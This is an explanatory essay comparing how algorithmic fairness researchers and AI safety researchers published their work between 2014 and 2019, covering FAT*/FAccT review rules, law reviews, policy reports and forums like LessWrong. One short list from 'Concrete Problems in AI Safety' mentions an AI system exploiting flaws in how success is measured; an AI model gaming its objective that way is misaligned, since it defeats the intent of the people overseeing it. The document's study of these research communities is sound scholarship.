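# How fairness scholars and AI safety researchers published their work in the late 2010s

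## The two communities and what publication does

Between about 2014 and 2019, two groups of researchers worked on the harms of artificial intelligence and published their work differently. Fairness researchers studied bias, accountability and transparency in algorithmic systems, many of them already in use. They came from computer science, law, social science and policy, and they published much of their work through a refereed conference, law reviews, policy reports and the press. AI safety researchers wanted to prevent accidents and catastrophes from advanced AI. Many of them called their subject "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. They relied more on preprints (papers posted publicly before or without expert review), reports from their own organisations, blogs and the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2018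 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety institute in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its results. These differences were a matter of degree, since fairness researchers also wrote blog posts and preprints, and safety researchers also published refereed papers.

### Fairness researchers

The fairness community first met under its own name on 12 December 2014, at a one-day workshop in Montreal called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), held alongside NIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers pointed to growing anxiety about the use of machine learning in decisions on commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They also cited a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which had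 warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. The organisers turned that warning into technical questions, asking how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and whether an outsider could test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left a technology company in 2011 to write about these problems, was in the audience. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, a 2014 post on her blog mathbabe, she credited the organisers, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, with bringing together people from law, computer science and policy. As far as she knew, nobody else had been thinking about these questions when she started.

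The workshop led to a conference, FAT*, which first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. It joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019 and later took the name ACM FAccT. Three weeks before the first meeting, the organisers said in a press release that they expected more than 450 people, including policymakers and practitioners. A committee of 46 researchers had chosen 17 peer-reviewed papers. One of the two prize-winning papers examined a risk model for screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference's funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook.

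Computer scientists supplied most of the papers. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read all 224 papers in the proceedings from 2018 to 2021. They labelled 61.3 per cent as science and engineering, 29.7 per cent as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 9.9 per cent as law, with some papers under several labels. The first two meetings probably leaned further towards computing than those averages suggest, because they also found that legal, social science and ethics themes grew over the four years, with much of the growth in 2021.

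Fairness researchers wanted to reach courts, agencies, companies and voters, who could change how institutions behave. When Laufer and colleagues asked people affiliated with the conference what "impact" should mean, the answers included influence on policy, changes in how companies develop software, and better public understanding. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the answers are weak evidence about the whole community. The papers were aimed more at companies than at regulators. Most accountability papers proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, and Laufer and colleagues found little on regulation or enforcement.

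### AI safety researchers

The safety community grew out of philosophy and online writing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who both feared that a machine much more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe if nobody had solved the problem of controlling it. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, from Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned this worry into a research agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They described five problems:

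- an AI system causes damage as a side effect of pursuing its goal;
- it exploits a flaw in the way its designers measure success;
- its task is too large or costly for people to supervise closely;
- it does something dangerous while exploring what works;
- it fails when conditions differ from those in its training.

Roytburg and Miller compare AI safety with AI ethics, a somewhat wider category than fairness research. They write that safety researchers tend to explain failure as the result of a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers see it as the product of social systems that carry old inequities into software. Their comparison is brief and was written years later, and it fits the lawyers and social scientists better than the computer scientists at FAT/ML. One of the workshop's opening questions in 2014 was how to achieve accuracy under a fairness constraint, which is also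 a question about specifying an objective.

Safety researchers worked in a small number of places: MIRI, founded in 2000; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. A few donors paid for much of their work. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a public wiki, Elon Musk gave 10 million dollars for a round of research grants in 2015. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded 5.6 million dollars to the Berkeley centre in 2016, and 30 million to OpenAI and 3.75 million to MIRI in 2017.

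Much of the AI safety writing addressed the field's researchers and funders. From December 2016, an annual post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good with their donations and careers, reviewed the year's safety research and compared the organisations behind it as charities. From late 2017, a small prize, initially 5,000 dollars, was open to anyone who posted alignment work publicly, and journal or conference publication was not required. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the community developed and passed on its ideas, treats research papers as one channel alongside web forums, career advice, forecasting, and prize competitions.

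Some safety researchers addressed the public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) were books for general readers, and Stephen Hawking and other well-known scientists signed an open letter in January 2015. A later talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes the safety community's members as spread across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gave them a voice in wider debates about AI.

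### The four functions of publishing

A researcher who posts an essay online and one who prints an article in a journal have both made their work public, but the journal has done several other things as well. The usual account of those things comes from Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts, two Dutch scholars who set it out at a conference in 1997. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, give four functions:

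- registration establishes who had a finding first;
- certification tells a reader that someone competent has checked the work;
- awareness lets other researchers learn that the work exists;
- archiving preserves it for later readers.

*Rethinking Scholarly Communication* (Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues, 2004) uses the same scheme and adds a fifth function, rewarding, by which publications earn their authors standing and promotion. Rowland, in *Print Journals*, finds the underlying idea, that journals have purposes other than spreading information, in works from 1968 onwards. Mabe traces all four functions back to *Philosophical Transactions*, which Henry Oldenburg began in London in 1665. The council of the Royal Society reviewed the contributions before approving a selection, which Mabe counts as the first recorded peer review.

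A printed journal performs all the functions at once. Editors record the date a manuscript arrives (registration), referees check it (certification), subscribers read it (awareness) and libraries keep it (archiving). Online, different people can do these jobs at different times, and some may not get done. In a set of slides on preprints, Van de Sompel (2000) marked "yes" for registration and awareness and "no" for certification, archiving and reward. Four years later, Van de Sompel and colleagues credited arXiv, the free preprint repository that physicists had used since 1991, with archiving, because separately run mirror sites kept copies. They also credited it with a basic form of certification, because established users had to endorse new submitters and volunteers lightly filtered submissions. They wrote that arXiv still depended on journals for a thorough check.

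The two communities differed most in certification. Roosendaal and colleagues distinguish an author system, in which a refereed outlet accepts or rejects work before publication, from a reader system, in which authors publish first and readers judge afterwards. Neither system can guarantee truth. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they say that acceptance only marks a claim as worth further criticism. They still prefer the author system, because someone reading a refereed paper knows that it has passed some test. They expect the reader system to produce more papers of lower quality and to deter some authors who fear open rejection. They also ask who would choose the reviewers, and say that neither the author nor the author's employer should.

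Van de Sompel and colleagues saw more promise in separating the functions. Several bodies could certify the same paper in different ways, each research community could decide how early a result should enter the record, and discoveries would spread faster. The disagreement is largely about what happens in practice. Checking after publication can be as good as refereeing if competent people do it and a stranger can later see that they did, since a paper with no comments may be sound or may not have been read.

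### The outlets

The fairness conference used double-blind peer review, in which experts assess a paper before publication and neither side knows the other's names. The proceedings printed accepted archival papers in full and non-archival papers only as abstracts, so that their authors could still send them to journals. Of the 224 papers that Laufer and colleagues collected, 186 were full-length. A law review is a journal of legal scholarship, usually edited by students in the United States. A policy report is a study that a research institute or campaign group publishes itself, mainly for officials and journalists. Press coverage includes reporters' own investigations of algorithms as well as articles by and about researchers.

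Among AI safety researchers, the preprint was the closest thing to a conventional paper. Fairness researchers also used preprints, on arXiv or on SSRN, its counterpart for law and social science. A technical report is a paper that the authors' own organisation issues. A blog carries whatever the person or organisation that owns it chooses to post. LessWrong is a public discussion site on reasoning and AI, where readers' votes give each post a score called karma. Its team relaunched it on new software in 2017–2018. The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a research forum for invited members, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong.

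The delays in the table are rough orders of magnitude for the period, counted from the finished draft.

| Outlet | Who decides what appears | When checking happens | Typical delay | Permanent citable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed conference (FAT*) | Programme committee, on reviewers' advice | Before | Several months | Yes for archival papers; abstract only for the rest |
| Law review | Editors, usually students in the US | Before, mostly by the editors | Many months, sometimes over a year | Yes |
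| Policy report | The institute that publishes it | Before, if the institute arranges it | Weeks to months | Usually a fixed document, with no assured archive |
| Press | Newsroom editors | Before, by editors rather than academic referees | Days; months for investigations | Yes, in the outlet's archive |
| Preprint (arXiv, SSRN) | The author, subject to light screening | After, or never, unless a journal or conference takes it up | Days | Yes on arXiv, with dated versions; less secure elsewhere |
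| Technical report | The authors' own organisation | Before, if the organisation arranges it | At the organisation's choice | Usually a fixed document, with no assured archive |
| Blog | The owner | After, or never | None | A link; the owner can change or delete the text |
| LessWrong | Any registered user, subject to moderators | After, through comments and votes | None | A link; the author can edit the text |
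| Alignment Forum | Invited members | After, through comments and votes | None | As for LessWrong |

In both policy reports and technical reports, the author's employer arranges any checking, a weakness that Roosendaal and colleagues identified. Fairness researchers relied on policy reports and safety researchers on technical reports, so this shared weakness is one reason to treat the contrast between the communities as a matter of degree. Authors also moved between outlets. O'Neil reported on FAT/ML in a blog post, and a 2018 survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, appeared both on arXiv and at the refereed International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A single paper could start as a preprint and become a refereed publication months later.

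The communities differed more in where their members needed to publish. Barocas, the general chair of FAT* in 2018, and Sorelle Friedler, its programme committee co-chair, were both assistant professors, a rank at which promotion normally depends on refereed work. A researcher at MIRI answered to colleagues and donors, who could judge a blog post or an internal draft for themselves. The fifth function, reward, therefore probably explains part of the difference. It explains less about academics at the Berkeley centre, who worked under ordinary university incentives but also wrote for the Alignment Forum.

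### Main events, 2014–2019

Dates on the safety side mostly follow *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 12 December 2014: the first FAT/ML workshop meets in Montreal.
- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, holds a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico; the open letter on AI research priorities appears the same month.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces its founding.
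- 23 May 2016: ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, publishes "Machine Bias", its investigation of a risk score that American courts used for defendants.
- June 2016: the *California Law Review* prints "Big Data's Disparate Impact" by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.
- 21 June 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" goes up on arXiv.
- August 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley.
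- 23–24 February 2018: the first FAT* conference meets in New York.
- 9 April 2018: OpenAI publishes a charter in which it expects safety concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.
- 29 October 2018: the Alignment Forum opens fully, after a test period that began in July.
- 22 November 2018: MIRI announces that its research will be "nondisclosed-by-default", so that results stay internal unless the institute decides to release them.
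- January 2019: FAT* meets in Atlanta, now affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI describes its language model GPT-2 but holds back the full version, citing possible misuse.
- 5 November 2019: OpenAI releases the full GPT-2, the last step of a staged release that began with smaller versions.

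## Refereed conferences in fairness research

The FAT/ML workshop met five times between December 2014 and July 2018. A workshop suited a new subject because authors could present early work and still publish the same research elsewhere, since workshop papers did not usually count as formal publications. For the same reason, a FAT/ML paper did little for a young academic who needed refereed work. Similar workshops started on recommender systems (software that suggests films, news or products), language processing, and the transparency of data and algorithms.

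FAT* brought these groups into one refereed conference and invited lawyers, social scientists and policy experts to join them. Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* that the asterisk, pronounced "star", is a computing wildcard that signalled a wider range than any of the workshops had. The FAT/ML workshop continued for a time alongside the conference, holding its fifth meeting in Stockholm in July 2018, five months after the first FAT*.

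### The first two conferences

The first FAT*, held in 2018, was small and selective, with 17 refereed papers and six tutorials. Michael Veale, a publicity chair for the 2019 conference, later wrote in a call for papers that the 2018 meeting had sold out with 450 attendees and had accepted 25 per cent of submissions. At that rate, it would have received about 68 submissions. The funders were the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and the software company H2O.ai. FAT* described their support as "grants and unrestricted gifts".

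The 17 papers included a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, an essay on political philosophy, and "Gender Shades", an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. FAT* listed two of its tutorials as "Translating to Computer Science" and two as "Translating to Social Science". In one, a member of a New York legal aid organisation, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained pre-trial detention to computer scientists. In another, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and their politics to social scientists.

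The field had so few specialists that the same people wrote papers, reviewed them and organised the conference. Sorelle Friedler co-chaired the programme committee and co-wrote two of the 17 papers. Such overlap is common in computer science, and conferences normally keep authors out of decisions on their own work. The 2018 call for papers did not describe how the committee handled these cases.

The *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR) published the 2018 FAT* papers as volume 81, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). The original call for papers on the conference's website named PMLR, and FAT* told authors to sign a PMLR licence in its instructions for final versions. A historical note from ACM FAccT on the same website wrongly names the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The mistake probably arose because PMLR is the new name of the journal's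 old workshop and conference proceedings, as Talbot (2022) records in *jmlr bundle*, the notes to a formatting package for the series. The difference affects who checked the work, because a journal organises its own refereeing, while PMLR prints papers that a conference committee has already refereed.

When FAT* affiliated with ACM for its 2019 meeting, its proceedings moved to the ACM Digital Library. Authors would have noticed few other changes, because the 2018 organisers had already borrowed ACM's page template and authorship rules. But the committee grew from 46 to about 120 people, and eight tracks replaced the six topics of 2018, including one for empirical studies of any kind and another for law, policy and "humanistic/critical analysis".

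### One paper under the 2018 rules

Suppose a law professor and a computer scientist have audited a program that scores applicants for rental flats. They sent it invented applications that differed only in surname, and argue that the results bear on housing discrimination law. The steps and dates below are from the 2018 call.

**Registration, 29 September 2017.** The authors picked one or more of six topics:

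1. theory and security;
2. statistics, machine learning and related fields;
3. programming languages, databases and other systems;
4. user studies, visualisation and the ways people interact with computers;
5. audits of algorithms, and other measurement;
6. law, social science and policy.

Each topic had its own chairs, and the choice of topic determined the pool of reviewers. It made sense for these two authors to pick both audits and law. If they had picked only audits, perhaps no lawyer would have read the legal half of the paper, although the chairs could move a submission that seemed misplaced. Five of the six topics covered kinds of computing research, and lawyers, sociologists and policy analysts all shared the sixth. At registration the authors also chose between archival and non-archival submission.

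For submission on 6 October 2017, the paper had to be 8 to 10 pages long, including tables and references. The authors could add appendices of any length, but reviewers did not have to read them, so the whole argument had to fit into ten pages. The limit was familiar to the computer scientist but severe for the lawyer, whose law review articles would normally run much longer.

Review was double-blind. Authors removed their names and employers from their papers and referred to their own earlier work in the third person. The committee would reject without review any paper that broke these rules. The aim was to keep reviewers from knowing whether a famous professor or a student had written a paper, though some could probably guess in a field with perhaps 68 submissions.

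Papers that experimented on users or on systems already in use, or that relied on sensitive personal data, had to meet extra ethical conditions. The rental audit experimented on a working system, using invented applicants. The rules allowed such deception only where it was essential, and authors had to limit any harm and disclose the audit afterwards. Approval from a university's ethics board might be necessary but might not be enough. The committee could weigh a study's ethics in the same way as its technical soundness, and authors had to answer questions quickly.

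Authors received decisions on 17 November 2017, after six weeks. Those with accepted papers had until 17 December to make the reviewers' suggested changes, and the conference asked them to put their data and code online where ethics rules and intellectual property allowed. The schedule had no second round for reviewers to check the changes, and no copy-editor would look at the text. At least one author then had to present the paper in New York.

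Refereeing gave readers of the proceedings some assurance, since specialists whom the authors had not chosen had read each paper and preferred it to about three others. But readers could not see the reviews, so they could not tell whether a lawyer had examined a paper's legal argument or what doubts the reviewers had.

### The non-archival option

The choice at registration mattered because the authors came from professions with different publishing habits. Computer scientists treat refereed conference proceedings as equal in rigour to journals, as FAccT notes in its 2027 call for papers, so an archival paper would have given the computer scientist a full publication. Legal scholars, philosophers and many social scientists build their careers on journal articles, and a journal may refuse an article that has already appeared in full elsewhere. An archival paper at FAT* could therefore have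 kept the law professor from publishing the work in a law review.

The non-archival option avoided that drawback. The paper went through the same review and its authors gave the same talk, but the proceedings contained only a one-page extended abstract. Reviewers did not know which option the authors had chosen. Knowing might have led them to judge a non-archival paper more leniently or take it less seriously.

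Two of the 17 papers in the 2018 volume are one page long, the length set for non-archival work. In one, the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles discuss whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They published the full argument as *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*. The journal issue is dated 2017 and the conference met in February 2018, so the non-archival option was also used for articles that a journal had already accepted. The 2019 rules explicitly required authors with a paper under review at a journal to choose the non-archival track.

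The other one-page paper came from outside academic law. In *Mixed Messages?*, Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018) argued that automated tools cannot judge social media posts with the nuance that policymakers expect. The conference refereed the work, but the full version came out as a policy report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Washington advocacy organisation where two of the three worked.

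With this option, readers of the proceedings got only one page of the full paper that reviewers had approved, and any version a journal later printed could differ from the one reviewed. The computer scientist in the imagined pair would also have had an abstract where colleagues had a paper. Most authors chose archival publication. Of the 224 items in the proceedings from 2018 to 2021, 38 (about 17 per cent) were abstracts.

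### What the conference published

Laufer and colleagues labelled each of those 224 items by hand, ran a topic model (a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together) on the archival papers, and mapped which papers cited each other. By their labels, 69 per cent of the papers dealt with fairness, 26 per cent with transparency, 26 per cent with accountability and 17 per cent with long-term impact, and some papers had more than one label. The most common subject under "long-term impact" was trust and disinformation, and the label did not refer to the catastrophes that worried AI safety researchers.

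Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between social groups, and few were about whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. The topic model and the citation map showed a concentration on machine learning. The topic model probably overstates this concentration because it left out the abstracts of papers submitted under the non-archival option, which existed for lawyers and others outside computing. The hand labels covered the abstracts but recorded only broad disciplines, and they put most papers under science and engineering.

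The papers also relied on a narrow range of datasets. Only 23 of the 224 used original empirical datasets. Among the 75 that used an existing dataset, the most common were Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit, with Adult Income and COMPAS each appearing in more than a sixth of those papers. COMPAS, one of the main test cases for refereed work, is court risk-score data that the newsroom ProPublica had compiled for "Machine Bias". Reviewers could check how an author had used such data, but any faults in the data affected much of the literature.

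### Reviewing across disciplines

Members of the conference doubted its mixed reviewing more than any other part of it. Laufer and colleagues asked them in a survey how far the conference had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines, and the average answer was 3.95 on a five-point scale. When asked how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review, respondents gave an average of 3.11. The standard error was 0.229, so the true average among people like them could plausibly lie between about 2.7 and 3.6, which is consistent with mixed reviewing having done neither harm nor good. The answers did not seem to vary with the respondent's field.

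In their written comments, several respondents proposed separate tracks and reviewers for each kind of expertise. FAT* had matched reviewers to topics since 2018, so these respondents either wanted a stricter division or thought the existing one did not work. Another respondent objected that strict division would create silos, in which people review only work from their own discipline, and said the conference should rise above disciplinary standards. A lawyer is the best judge of the rental audit's legal argument, but a computer scientist who cannot follow that argument has found a real fault in a paper for a mixed audience.

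Other respondents asked the organisers to publish clearer standards, to train reviewers, and possibly to reveal what expertise each paper's reviewers had. One thought the conference curated too heavily and should accept all work that was new, correct and within its scope. The comments also described a divide between engineers, social scientists and activists. One person had heard others speak of engineers with "true disdain", and another complained of a preference for small improvements to technologies that perhaps should not exist.

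The survey's response rate of 6.5 per cent limits what these answers can show, and only 42 of the 60 respondents commented on the conference's faults and possible remedies. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the results may exaggerate the complaints. But the mailing list of published authors, reviewers and organisers left out people whose papers the conference had rejected, who had the most reason to complain about its reviewing. Of the 54 who described their politics, none chose conservative or libertarian. Laufer and colleagues, who all identify as liberal or left-wing, acknowledge that their own views shaped their questions. They also published the study at the conference it assessed.

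The survey covered the conferences of 2018 to 2021, and at least one respondent alluded to bad relations with industry "in the past year". The comments show a range of views that members held by the time of the survey, but they are little evidence of how common any of those views were in 2018 or 2019.

### Company money and company researchers

Technology companies took part in the conference from the beginning, and Google and Facebook helped fund it in 2018. According to FAccT's *ACM FAT* 2019 Committees*, one of the two general chairs and one of the two programme chairs in 2019 worked at Microsoft Research, and four of the 23 track chairs worked at Google or Microsoft. Track chairs oversaw the papers in their area, so companies whose products the conference examined employed some of the people who ran its reviewing.

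Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that this arrangement lets companies display a commitment to ethics while the conference neglects the people whom their systems harm most. They draw on medicine, where reviews of many clinical trials have found that trials with company funding more often produce results that suit the company. The individual trials can be well run, but bias enters through the choice of questions, the reading of results and the decision about which findings to publish. They also cite the tobacco industry, which for decades gave scientists money without directing their work and favoured those whose research did not threaten it. If that comparison is right, the lack of restrictions on the gifts to FAT* is only a partial defence.

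Young and colleagues' main example is a paper that the conference accepted in 2021. It reports an audit by Northeastern University researchers of hiring software made by Pymetrics. The company paid the university team, gave them access to its source code, and agreed with them on a limited set of questions. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Young and colleagues say that the conference's acceptance legitimized the paper in the eyes of the public.

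They ask the conference for three changes. It should do more than require funding disclosure to manage conflicts of interest, as medical research tries to do. It should make room for advocates and activists who can speak directly about harm. And it should encourage open disagreement instead of what they call a manufactured consensus.

Parts of this case can be answered. Outside researchers can rarely see the source code of a commercial hiring system, and the Pymetrics team could see it because the company cooperated. Some members of the conference wanted industry to stay. One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents hoped the conference could find a way for companies to contribute meaningfully, because they employed many good researchers. The medical evidence is also stronger than the evidence about the conference, because it rests on comparisons of many trials with and without company money.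 A single audit, however conflicted, cannot show that company funding changed the findings of the fairness literature as a whole. None of this answers Young and colleagues' strongest point, which is that acceptance certifies a paper's methods but the public may take it to certify the product.

The conference later adopted some disclosure rules. In its author guide for 2027, FAccT (2026) says that authors "may" include a statement of competing interests where it applies, covering funding, second employers and other outside interests. Readers can see the statement, but authors must leave it out of the version that reviewers see, because it could reveal who they are. A reviewer of a future audit would still not learn from it that half the audit's authors worked for the company under audit. FAccT has not taken up one respondent's suggestion to limit corporate researchers' role in organising the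 conference. One of the four programme chairs for 2026 works at Google Research, and so does one of the four for 2027.

### The 2026 and 2027 rules

The conference still uses its 2018 framework, but nearly every part of it has grown. In 2026 it received 985 submissions and accepted 325, or 33 per cent (FAccT, 2026). It had 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who each oversaw the reviewing of a group of papers. Each paper that passed the initial checks had three reviewers. The main addition was a "revise and resubmit" stage like that of a journal. The committee accepted 109 papers at once and sent 304 back for changes, then accepted 216 of those after a second reading.

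The programme chairs acknowledged that some reviews were too thin to help authors or area chairs, some reviewers stopped responding, and some authors made every requested change and were still rejected. Reviewers also spent time on papers that they suspected contained undisclosed AI-generated text.

For 2027 FAccT has lengthened the schedule, which the 2026 chairs had recommended. The table compares its rules with those of the first conference.

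| Rule | FAT* 2018 | FAccT 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| How papers reach reviewers | Six topics | Six focus areas, plus bidding by reviewers |
| Authors' names | Hidden from reviewers | Hidden from reviewers |
| Length | 8–10 two-column pages, including references | Up to 14 single-column pages, excluding references |
| First decision | 6 weeks after the deadline | 7 weeks after the deadline |
| Chance to revise before a final decision | None in the schedule | Yes, with a second review |
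| Final decision | 6 weeks after the deadline | 20 weeks after the deadline |
| Archival or non-archival | Authors choose; reviewers do not know | Authors choose; reviewers do not know |
| Text written by AI | No rule | Forbidden; authors must state any use of AI tools |
| Proceedings | PMLR | ACM Digital Library |

In its 2027 call for papers, FAccT requires every author to sign up as a possible reviewer, although its author guide only encourages one author per paper to do so. In its 2026 call, FAccT justified the non-archival option in nearly the same terms as in 2018, but named law reviews as well as journals.

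Both recent calls also exclude work without deep engagement with the social side of computing and work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", but they list "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" as a welcome topic. The 2018 call had no such exclusions, and its list of topics did not mention AI safety.

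## Law reviews, policy reports and journalism in fairness research

Two of the best-known works on algorithmic fairness appeared before the first FAT* conference met in February 2018, and neither went through conventional peer review. Law students chose and edited *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an article on employment discrimination law by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Newsroom editors approved *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk score. Research institutes also published policy reports, which they checked themselves. Students, editors and institute staff looked for different mistakes than academic referees do.

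### How law reviews choose and check articles

Most American law schools have at least one law review, and second- and third-year students decide what it publishes. An author sends a finished draft to dozens of journals at once, which refereed journals in most other fields forbid. Offers usually expire within days, and in that time the author tells more prestigious journals about the offer and asks them for a quick decision, which lawyers call expediting. Editors at the leading journals therefore read some manuscripts mainly because another board of students has already accepted them.

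Most of the checking comes after acceptance. Students look up the sources in the footnotes, which can number in the hundreds, to confirm that each source exists, is quoted exactly and supports the sentence it is cited for. They also expect detailed citations. In *The Racist Algorithm*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, a footnote citing a magazine story about Uber gives the date and time of publication, the web address and the address of an archived copy, so readers can still check the claim if the magazine deletes the story. Conference referees rarely check sources this closely. But the students do not normally rerun an author's statistics, and few of them could judge whether an account of machine learning was right.

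Specialists usually read the work earlier, as a draft. Legal scholars post drafts on SSRN and take them to workshops where everyone is expected to have read the paper. Under the 2018 call for papers for We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, an interdisciplinary committee chose papers from anonymous abstracts due in November, four months before the final papers. At the conference, a discussant rather than the author presented each paper and criticised it for up to 15 minutes. The author then had five minutes to respond before the discussion opened to everyone.

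The Privacy Law Scholars Conference also gives papers a commentator. *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, acknowledges its lead commentator at the 2016 meeting, Seeta Peña Gangadharan, in its opening note. Barocas and Selbst also attended that meeting and commented on another scholar's article about discrimination in data-driven hiring. A commentator cannot reject a paper, and the author can ignore the advice, but readers of the printed article can see who commented on it, which readers of FAT* papers could not.

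Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, attacked student editing in his 2004 magazine essay "Against the Law Reviews". He argued that students choose the wrong subjects, cannot judge work that draws on other disciplines, and often make articles worse by editing them. Other critics add that editors with many submissions to sort through rely on the author's reputation or employer, which double-blind review is meant to hide. Defenders answer that students read more carefully than busy professors do, that the work trains them, and that simultaneous submission saves authors from waiting for one journal's rejection before trying the next. They also say that generalist editors will take up a subject that has no established specialists, which was an advantage for anyone writing about algorithms and discrimination law in 2014.

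Posner's complaint about how law reviews handle other disciplines applies to fairness research, which depends on statistics and computing as well as law. Student editors can confirm that a court held what an article claims, but for the technical claims, readers have to rely on the authors and on whoever commented on the draft.

### "Big Data's Disparate Impact", 2014 to 2016

Barocas studied data mining, and Selbst had designed circuits as an electrical engineer before law school. They wrote about Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination. It covers intentional discrimination and also "disparate impact", in which a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. An employer can defend such a rule as a business necessity if the rule predicts job performance.

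Barocas and Selbst argue that this defence suits data mining too well, because data mining is designed to find predictive correlations. If a company trains a program on past staff ratings by prejudiced managers, the program learns to predict prejudiced ratings accurately, and the company can cite that accuracy in court. Nobody meant to discriminate, and the law would then seem to permit the practice, even though the correlations reflect past injustice.

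Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst posted a draft of "Big Data's Disparate Impact" on SSRN on 11 August 2014. Cathy O'Neil discussed it on 20 October in a blog post of the same title. She appreciated the legal analysis but disputed what she took to be its assumption that people who build models would "notice" discriminatory treatment. When she had worked in advertising, she wrote, nobody measured a model's effects on users, only whether it raised profit.

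On 4 November the law professor James Grimmelmann reviewed the draft in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work. He called it one of the most interesting discussions of algorithmic prediction he had read. He retold its example of St George's Hospital, where a program trained to copy how admissions staff judged medical school applicants matched their judgments 90 to 95 per cent of the time and reproduced the staff's racism and sexism. Signed public reviews of unpublished articles are unusual, and Grimmelmann had the relevant expertise to write one. But Jotwell's full name is "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", so its readers would not expect it to publish a negative review.

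The abstract of "Big Data's Disparate Impact" changed as the draft circulated. In the 2014 version, which O'Neil quoted, Barocas and Selbst promised a technical and theoretical foundation for a policy debate that lacked one, and concluded that Title VII was "largely ill equipped" for the problem. The version in an SSRN record dated August 2015, Barocas and Selbst (2015), begins with the slogan "Big data claims to be neutral. It isn't." The final abstract drops the slogan and sets out the business necessity argument. It also describes a conflict in discrimination law between forbidding employers to classify people by race or sex and undoing the disadvantage of particular groups. It stresses that unintentional discrimination can be unusually hard to trace or to explain to a court. This is closer to O'Neil's point, but there is no evidence that she prompted the change.

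The *California Law Review* published the article (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) in June 2016, 22 months after the first draft. By then it had readers outside universities. Barocas and Selbst had summarised the problem for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces Title VII, in a statement on its website where they described the article as "forthcoming". SSRN has since counted more than 39,000 downloads.

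### AI Now and Data & Society

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, a year after holding a symposium of the same name with the White House. AI Now's staff and associates published a report each year from 2016 to 2019, drawing in the early years on meetings of invited experts. No outside editor could reject a report, and readers could not know what objections colleagues had raised.

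AI Now's reports led with numbered recommendations, written as instructions to agencies, companies and universities. The first recommendation in 2017 was that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. In 2018 AI Now asked companies to waive trade secrecy claims that hindered public accountability. An academic article with the same conclusions would normally have spent most of its length on evidence and left the instructions to a closing paragraph.

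In April 2018 Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker wrote a more detailed proposal for AI Now, "Algorithmic Impact Assessments". They borrowed the idea from the environmental studies that governments carry out before they build roads or dams. Before buying or using an automated decision system, a public agency would:

1. tell the public what systems it has or plans to have;
2. assess each system's likely effects on fairness and on particular communities;
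3. give outside researchers a way to examine the system;
4. invite public comment and answer it;
5. let people challenge assessments and decisions that they think are unfair.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, includes part of what AI Now proposed. It requires federal departments to complete an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they put an automated decision system into use. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside expert review and a final decision made by a human. Departments must publish the results, but the directive has no equivalent of AI Now's public comment period. Canadian officials were already drafting their own tool in 2018, so the shared name is not enough to tell how much they drew on AI Now's work.

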